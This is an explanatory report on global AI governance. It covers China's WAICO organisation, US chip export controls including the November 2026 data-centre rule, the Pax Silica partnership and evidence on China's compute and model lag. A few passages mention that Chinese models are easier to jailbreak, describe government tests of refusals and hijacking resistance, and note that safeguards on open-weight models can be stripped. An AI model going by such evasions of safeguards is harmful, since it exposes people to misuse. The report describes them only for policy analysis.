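Governments may still prefer the Chinese offer. Blablová pointed out that American policy had recently changed fast and confusingly, and that foreigners had briefly needed export licences to use models from Anthropic, an American developer. By comparison, China can look like the more predictable partner, even to governments that don't want to copy its rules.

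### A supplement to the UN or a rival?

Chinese officials present WAICO as a supplement to the UN. The founding agreement commits the organization to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and SESEC says WAICO is also meant to help implement the UN's Global Digital Compact. Xu (2025), a Beijing-based commentator for CGTN, welcomed the proposal as a "pivotal step" at a time when divisions in global technology are deepening.

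UN Secretary-General Guterres gave this case some support. He attended the signing and, at the conference the next day, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He said AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, adding, "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported his remarks alongside praise from Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who thought WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

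Guterres's presence gave the ceremony prestige, but WAICO is independent of the UN, so the General Assembly has no say over its budget, members or agenda. His argument about a handful of countries also applies to WAICO, because one country proposed the organization, hosts it and has most of the technology.

Michael Caster, who leads work on China at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, is the most critical of the three CEIAS contributors. He sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which Beijing promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control its own digital space, largely free of international human rights law. He thinks WAICO can succeed without replacing the UN, by bringing governments together, training their officials and making Chinese approaches seem normal. Its members can then argue for those approaches in more influential bodies. Caster noted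 that China already favours UN bodies where only states decide over forums such as the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society take part. Still, he called China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now.

Blablová also expects WAICO to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". But China already had much of this, since most of the signatories belong to the much larger Group of 77 and China. WAICO's 38 states are only a fifth of the UN's membership, so they could not win a vote alone. They would be useful if they agreed on a text before the larger bloc meets. There is no public sign of this yet, and the first real opportunity is the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If WAICO's members arrive with matching language that they did not use in Geneva, that will be good evidence for Caster and Blablová's view.

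Magliveras considers a more formal route, in which the UN invites WAICO to take part in the Dialogue in its own right. He also suggests that if the UN Panel were asked to draft a legal instrument on AI, which its present mandate doesn't allow, it could draw on WAICO's work.

Critics also worry that WAICO will spread Chinese technical standards. The agreement gives more support to this concern, because it lists coordinating standards among WAICO's functions. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body for former Soviet states, puts it first among the main functions. Most members will probably have few experts to draft alternatives to Chinese proposals, so those proposals might pass by consensus without any pressure from Beijing.

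Blablová, however, thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through infrastructure and models than through documents. A government that builds its services on a Chinese model takes on that model's limits and the tools that work with it, whether or not it has signed anything. This seems more plausible, and it makes WAICO less important than Caster suggests, because the models are available to everyone. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether it will lead to real pluralism or to countries adopting Chinese standards by default.

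WAICO has done too little for its record to settle the dispute. In August it was still working out its leadership and governance, according to SESEC. In November the Foreign Ministry said preparations were still under way and promised to continue them until the organization was operating. WAICO's main achievements so far are signatures and the first steps towards ratification.

### Which of the five tasks could WAICO do?

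WAICO is best suited to widening access to AI, and it doesn't need the United States to do that. China has models, trainers and a political reason to be generous. WAICO would show that it can widen access if, for example, Mozambique were running the weather-warning system Xi announced because WAICO had paid for it and trained the forecasters. The same system installed under a bilateral deal with China would not count.

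WAICO could make progress on common standards among its own members. A Kenyan regulator, for example, might accept a test done in Malaysia using a method the Council had approved. Blablová thinks WAICO could also improve safety, because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (talk out of their safety restrictions) than comparable Western ones. If WAICO persuaded Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously, everyone who downloads those models would benefit, including people in non-member countries. But regulators in Europe or the United States would be less likely to accept the results, since none of their governments will have helped shape the method.

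WAICO has no scientific body, although its Council may create subsidiary bodies. A scientific assessment from such a body would be suspected of reflecting Chinese policy, and it would duplicate the work of the UN Panel.

The gap between WAICO's position and its powers is widest on limiting dangerous AI development. China is a member by choice and its laboratories are close to the frontier, so it could use WAICO to accept checks on its own developers and let other members confirm them. Magliveras's account of the agreement describes no such arrangement. WAICO has no power to inspect Moonshot or DeepSeek, let alone OpenAI, or to delay their releases.

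If a Chinese open-weight model helped someone attack hospitals in Brazil, the Brazilian government could raise the matter in the Council, but it would have no agreed channel for an urgent warning and no right to see the developer's records.

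## How do US export controls govern AI beyond US borders?

BIS can stop a chipmaker in Taiwan from shipping chips to a buyer in Malaysia, even though neither company is American. Neither the UN nor WAICO has this power over companies. BIS has it because very few firms can make advanced chips and almost all of them use American tools.

### Who can hold up the supply

Nvidia and other American companies design most leading AI chips, using software from a handful of suppliers, mainly the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC then makes the chips in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

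The factories depend on even fewer suppliers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet light machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and its subsidiary in San Diego supplies their light source. Tokyo Electron in Japan and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply much of the equipment that coats, etches and inspects the silicon. A country that wanted to do without these firms would have to replace several at once, because one missing machine can stop a production line.

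### How American law reaches a foreign factory

A licence requirement means a seller needs BIS's permission before it ships a particular item to a particular country or customer, or for a particular use. BIS reviews applications with other departments and publishes its policy for deciding them. It refuses almost all applications that fall under a "presumption of denial", but applicants have a real chance under case-by-case review. BIS also writes licence exceptions, which let companies ship without applying for a licence if they meet set conditions.

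These requirements apply to goods leaving the United States and to American goods that someone re-exports from another country. The foreign direct product rule extends them to goods that have never been in the United States. For AI chips, the test has three steps:

1. The manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or its plant relies on equipment that derives from them.
2. The chip is powerful enough to be on the control list.
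3. The chip is going to a destination that the rule covers.

If a chip meets all three conditions, American export law applies to it as if it had been made in the United States. TSMC's AI chips meet the first because its plants use American equipment. The third condition now covers every country. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* rewrote this part of the regulations in January 2025, and BIS has since kept its worldwide scope, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

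However, a chip can fall under American law without needing a licence. BIS has jurisdiction over an AI chip that TSMC ships to a German company for ordinary use in Germany, but it doesn't require a licence for that shipment, as it would if the same chip went to a Malaysian company.

Foreign companies comply because the penalties are severe. TSMC stopped taking orders from the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, after BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei's suppliers. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million to settle charges that it had broken the same rule by selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. BIS can also cut a company off from American goods, which would be worse than a fine for a chipmaker because its factories need American spare parts and software to keep running.

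### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It justified the controls by citing military and security uses of AI, such as electronic warfare, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. A year later it lowered the limits because Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under them. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and wrote new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted similar controls.

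The AI Diffusion Rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, was far more ambitious and sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and fewer than 20 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed cut off. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country had a quota equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips up to 2027, and companies could buy more if they met security standards. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

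BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Industry, partners and allies had protested against it. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear throughout that time which parts still applied.

Meanwhile the administration reopened part of the Chinese market. In mid-2025 it agreed to license the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for Chinese buyers. In December President Trump said he would also allow the H200, which has as much processing power as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of denial for chips of this class with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a seller may ship no more than half as much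 of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users.

### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, the controls dealt mainly with where chips went and much less with who used them over the internet. A Chinese company could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without any controlled chip entering China. Derek Johnson of CyberScoop reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that US policymakers were also examining Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

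The new rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so BIS could put it into force before taking public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The announcement refers throughout to "super intelligence" chips, where earlier documents referred to AI.

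The main change is a control on how data centres use chips. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China and more than 20 other countries are under such an embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

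Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips if they are newer. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them are enough, and they would fit in five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI companies, which use hundreds of thousands of chips, but it makes sense if the aim is to catch Chinese developers who train capable models on far fewer. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100, for a total of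 only 2.7 times the new threshold.

BIS anticipated some obvious ways round the limit. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share work as a single system. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips have arrived. US export law usually doesn't cover foreign products with only a small share of American content, but it does cover servers containing these chips. The control exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show people.

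Much depends on what a supplier "knows". The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership. Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Those that don't get one could "face future export restrictions", a vaguer threat than a fine. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so companies may challenge them.

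The rule separately requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these five carry a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. Qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipment.

| Example | Does the supplier need a licence? |
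|---|---|
| A German company buys 5,000 H100s for European customers of its data centre in Frankfurt | No |
| The German company plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, if the supplier knows, because the data-centre control applies worldwide |
| A Malaysian company buys 100 H100s for its own research | Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| An American company buys 5,000 H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia, which has no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |
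| The American company plans to rent 1,000 of those to a Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary | Yes, if the supplier knows, because the ultimate parent is Chinese |

The exemption means a Malaysian data-centre operator must apply for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without applying. This may well reduce smuggling if American companies are easier for BIS to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

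Chip factories also face stricter rules. They must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless BIS has approved its designer or they can show that it isn't, and the new rule leaves fewer ways to show this. BIS also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the exceptions that supported the quotas and the control on model weights. Export law therefore no longer has a standing category for AI models, though the government can still restrict access to them in other ways, as it briefly did with Anthropic's.

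### What Pax Silica adds

BIS announced the rule on 15 November, the same day that Singapore, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a statement on protecting AI supply chains. The Commerce Department was therefore treating Singapore as a diversion risk while the State Department was treating it as a trusted partner.

The declaration came out of Pax Silica, whose seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August, and 35 countries behind a separate statement on AI opportunity. The partnership grew quickly before it had many concrete mechanisms such as financing, shared standards or joint procurement, probably because joining required little of members. An analyst at the National University of Singapore had told Fortune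 (2025) that expansion would depend on such mechanisms.

In the founding text, published by the Lithuanian government, the partners say they will "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for one another. The EU signed in June, hoping for more secure supplies and new business, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, described it that month as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". He also argued that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction, according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). That message fits awkwardly with BIS's rules, although the State and Commerce departments are both trying to get friendly countries, but not China, to build on American technology.

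The San Francisco Declaration is more specific about security. It defines the technologies and infrastructure that need protection, from production know-how to ports and power grids, and calls on the signatories to enforce their own protective policies more strictly. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists five proposed working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
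- adoption of AI across the economy
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- security and resilience

The declaration does not bind its signatories. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, and any specific measure will need a later decision. Besides the seven founders, only India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign, and Taiwan is only an observer of the partnership.

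The funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department took applications for its cargo-tracking project in Panama for only eight days in August, and by mid-November the outlet had found no confirmed winner.

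*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten countries of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Pax Silica is certainly exclusive, but the declaration does not blockade anything. The charge of a blockade fits BIS's rules much better.

### How allies used to coordinate

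During the Cold War the United States and its allies had a stronger arrangement, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they ran in Paris from 1950 to 1994. CoCom had no treaty, and its members enforced its decisions through their own laws. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China, and a member generally needed the consent of all the others to make an exception.

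CoCom still depended on American pressure. In the early 1980s, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress responded in 1988 with sanctions, including a three-year ban on imports from the Toshiba subsidiary.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, after the collapse of the Soviet bloc, CoCom's main target. Its 42 members include Russia but not China or Taiwan. They set lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, by consensus, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

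| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1950–1994 | Since 1996 | Since December 2025 |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No named country | No named country, but China in practice |
| Common control list | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can one member block another's sale? | Yes, if the goods are listed | No | No |
| Legal basis | Informal agreement | Nonbinding arrangement | Nonbinding declaration |

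Wassenaar is a poor tool for controlling AI chips because Russia can block additions to its control lists. Since 2024 the United States and several other members have therefore acted outside the arrangement, adopting matching controls on some chipmaking tools and quantum computers. The 2024 exemption for Japan and the Netherlands worked similarly, since a government that adopted its own controls could keep BIS from regulating its companies directly.

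Under CoCom, the United States needed its allies' consent to sell a listed item to communist countries. Allies have no such say over American sales today. The Dutch government restricts what ASML can sell to China, while the United States decides alone whether Nvidia may sell H200s there. Allies that give up sales under American pressure may reasonably ask why American companies can still sell to China.

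### Is this AI governance at all?

The export controls have legal force, but they govern access to compute, not what people do with it. A supplier would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group studying medical scans, while an American company could train the most capable model in the world on 100 times as many chips in Texas without one. The November rule doesn't require American developers to test a model, report an accident or hold back a release. Its declared purpose, as Johnson quotes it, is to undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. That would make little sense as the aim of a safety rule unless danger depended mainly on where a developer has its headquarters.

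Other governments also have no vote. Malaysia can send BIS a comment before 19 January, as any company can, but it can't block or amend a rule that determines how its own firms get chips. BIS's rules are still governance in a broad sense, even without other governments' consent, because people abroad follow them. But a government that never accepted the rules has little reason to help enforce them.

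Defenders of the controls reply that compute is the part of AI that governments can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the general case. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, officials can count chips and withhold them, and few companies can make them. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them. The paper also warns that control over compute could concentrate power and intrude on privacy, so it does not endorse every export rule.

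On this view, BIS is building tools that a safety agreement would need anyway. Suppliers have to find out who is using their chips and how many they use, and the government can attach conditions to a licence. The January 2026 rule already uses such conditions to make Chinese buyers screen their customers. BIS could in principle also require a foreign data centre to report very large training runs. This is a strong argument that the tools would be useful, but BIS collects the information for itself, and China would be unlikely to accept verification run by the agency that restricts its chip supply.

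Another argument for the controls is that if they keep China behind, American developers may be able to slow down for safety without losing their lead, and fewer companies would have to agree on any common limit. This depends on whether the controls have actually kept China behind, which is a question of evidence, and on whether American developers would use the extra time for safety. Export law doesn't require them to.

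## Have the chip controls restrained China?

The controls could restrain China by leaving it with less compute, making its models less capable, or leading its developers to behave more safely. There is good evidence that they have reduced China's compute, much weaker evidence that they have made its models less capable, and almost none that they have made its developers behave more safely.

### How much compute China has

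Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Cottier and Bye began with satellite images. AI servers give off so much heat that the size and number of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power its computers can use. One group of buildings had few cooling towers, so they ruled it out. Four others had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and signs such as moving fans suggested that three of the four were running.

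The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months earlier, mostly its Ascend 910C. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, according to Huawei's published figures. On these assumptions, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The site could therefore have anywhere from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity.

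Horinger could be atypical, but Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will have the computing power of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

A lack of buildings or electricity doesn't explain the gap in AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China therefore has over 40% as much capacity as the United States but has received only about a seventh as much AI compute since 2022.

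China is short of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillion 4-bit operations per second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |

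The controls contribute to both the lower speed and the lower volume of Huawei's chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes them, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit on production for now. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

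The research firm SemiAnalysis has been more optimistic about Huawei. It calculated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it.

Chinese companies are still building large sites with domestic chips. In July, James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai had finished a site that used only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. At full power, the site would be several times the size of Horinger, so China's total computing capacity depends a good deal on how quickly companies can fill such sites with chips.

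### Ways round the controls

Some chips reach China through third countries. For example, a company buys them for a data centre in Malaysia, and then someone ships them on under a false declaration. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, which suggests that the trade is large.

The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere, Malaysia has opened its own inquiry, and the US Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive,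 Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

The official statements in Tang's report don't give the number of diverted chips. Megaspeed's reported $12 billion in deals provides a rough upper limit. At Epoch AI's approximate price of $40,000 for a B300, that money would buy 300,000 chips with the computing power of about 750,000 H100s, nearly as much as Huawei will produce in 2026. The true figure must be lower, because part of the money would have gone on servers and networking, and because Megaspeed ran many of its chips in South-East Asia.

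Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which was mostly legal until the November 2026 rule. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way. The upper figure is close to half of all advanced AI compute sold since 2022 and seems implausibly high, as it depends on how much capacity American developers leave unused. But even the lower figure is eight times Horinger's capacity. Estimates of each country's share of AI compute usually count chips by location, so they leave out what Chinese developers rent abroad.

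Cloud companies don't publish their sales to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers. The November rule requires some data centres to do this, so the estimates may improve.

Distillation avoids the chip rules. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model over the internet and trains its own model on the answers, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities independently. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. In September, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, The Next Web reported.

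Nobody has published a good measure of how much distillation helps. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is probably better for catching up than for overtaking, because the developer needs a stronger model to copy.

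### How far behind Chinese models are

The shortest recent estimate of China's lag behind the United States is three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier.

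This measure of the lag depends on the date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it will grow daily until a better Chinese model appears. The measure also covers only public models, and American companies may have had stronger ones in private.

Government tests show larger gaps in some skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model within two percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide to the models' abilities.

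Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, also did much worse on cyberattacks than on coding. UK AISI and CAISI asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The Decoder thought this uneven profile fitted the distillation allegations. That is plausible, because American developers block many cyber requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would have few such examples to learn from. But Moonshot may simply have put less work into those skills.

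China's lag has not grown as the controls have tightened, though it should have if compute were all that mattered. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, and most 2026 estimates are between three and eight. Ways round the controls explain some of this, and Chinese developers have also learned to train good models with fewer chips.

Access to chips does not guarantee a good model either. Amazon can buy any chip, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

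Chinese chips are already good enough to run strong models for users. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. One version of the 950 suits the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. That stage needs less memory speed than generating the answer, so Huawei could use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories mass-produce.

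Training models on Chinese chips is harder, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for it when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. One sign of change is that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

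### Whether Chinese developers behave more safely

The controls apply equally to careful and careless developers, so there is little reason to expect them to improve safety, except by making dangerous models harder to build.

Safeguards on Chinese models have improved a little. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models in 2025. In CAISI's tests the following July, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests and resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and it never refused to build working exploits when testers didn't state a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards anyway.

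The controls may even have made this last problem worse. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the changing supply of chips to the recent boom in open models. A company that lacks the compute to serve customers around the world gains more from letting them run the model themselves. That would give Chinese developers who are short of chips an extra reason to publish their weights, which no one can then recall. But these developers have other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, so it is hard to say how much the shortage adds.

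The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use. If the report is right, the chip shortage slowed a frontier developer. This is the closest thing to evidence that the controls pass the test for verified limits, but the delay had nothing to do with whether R2 was dangerous, and no foreign government had a right to check.

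### What the controls have cost

China has retaliated with controls on materials. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in some chips and military equipment. In April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic components.

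The disputes over chips and minerals then merged. In late September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule much like the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each side suspended its new measure for a year. China had shown that it could make Washington suspend an export control.

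Fear of retaliation may also have slowed enforcement. According to Tang, Trump suggested in November 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

American companies have lost sales, too. Nvidia sold no H20 chips in China between May and July 2025, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The company could absorb the loss, since its data-centre computing revenue was still $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier.

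Lifting a restriction doesn't necessarily restore sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Chinese developers tend to prefer Western chips for training, so the reluctance more likely comes from their government than from them. Some of China's current shortage is therefore its own choice, though it might not have made that choice if Washington had never cut off its supply.

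### A useful lead or a faster rival?

Supporters of the controls say they have given the United States a lead. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. The Council on Foreign Relations argued for keeping the controls because three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

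That is a strong argument that the controls matter for compute, but a weaker one about safety, because the lead is short. If every American developer stopped for four months to test its models, the best public Chinese model might catch up on Raschka's measure, though American companies' private models would extend their lead somewhat. Besides, many supporters of the controls want the lead so that American companies can move faster.

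Critics think the controls have mostly sped up the growth of a rival supply chain, and Huawei's production is on course to nearly double in 2026. But a Huawei executive's claim in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions was premature. Epoch AI expects the on-paper gap between Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's to widen from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold in 2027, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since the mid-2010s, so the controls did not create its wish for self-sufficiency.

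The chip controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers more customers. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company had little reason to put up with Huawei's software when it could buy from Nvidia, and every company that now uses it helps Huawei fix it. The controls may not hurt the United States until the 2030s, when China could have a supply chain that Washington can't cut off. Any later agreement that relied on controlling chips would then need Beijing's help.

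The damage to goodwill is harder to judge. Chinese officials cite the controls as proof that Washington wants to hold their country back, which makes American safety proposals easier to dismiss. Yet Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI in the same week the November rule took effect. The controls evidently don't rule out every agreement, but a general promise like this commits China to much less than opening its data centres to inspectors would.

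No one can observe what China would have done without the controls. Its companies might have bought millions more Nvidia chips and caught up, or they might have stayed about half a year behind because American companies had more money and experience. German and French companies could buy chips while the controls were in force and none of them has built a frontier model, so access to chips alone can't explain who builds one. China's data-centre capacity is also uncertain, with published estimates differing by a factor of 15.

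The policy has also changed too often for a clean before-and-after comparison. Allowing H200 sales could have been a partial test. If China had bought many of the chips and its models' lag behind American ones had then shrunk, that would have been evidence that the controls had been holding Chinese models back. But China ordered too few for a meaningful test.

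## Why might a missing superpower undo an agreement?

The harm done when the United States or China stays out of an agreement depends partly on what the members want from it. One capable country can supply some benefits for everyone, while other benefits require restraint from every country that could spoil them. Economists worked out this difference in research on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. States therefore have an incentive to free ride, which means enjoying an agreement's benefits without contributing to them.

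### Three kinds of public good

Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land. The sea gets in at the weakest dike, so the smallest contribution determines how safe everyone is. In the other case, only the largest contribution counts. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, the world needs only the best vaccine they find.

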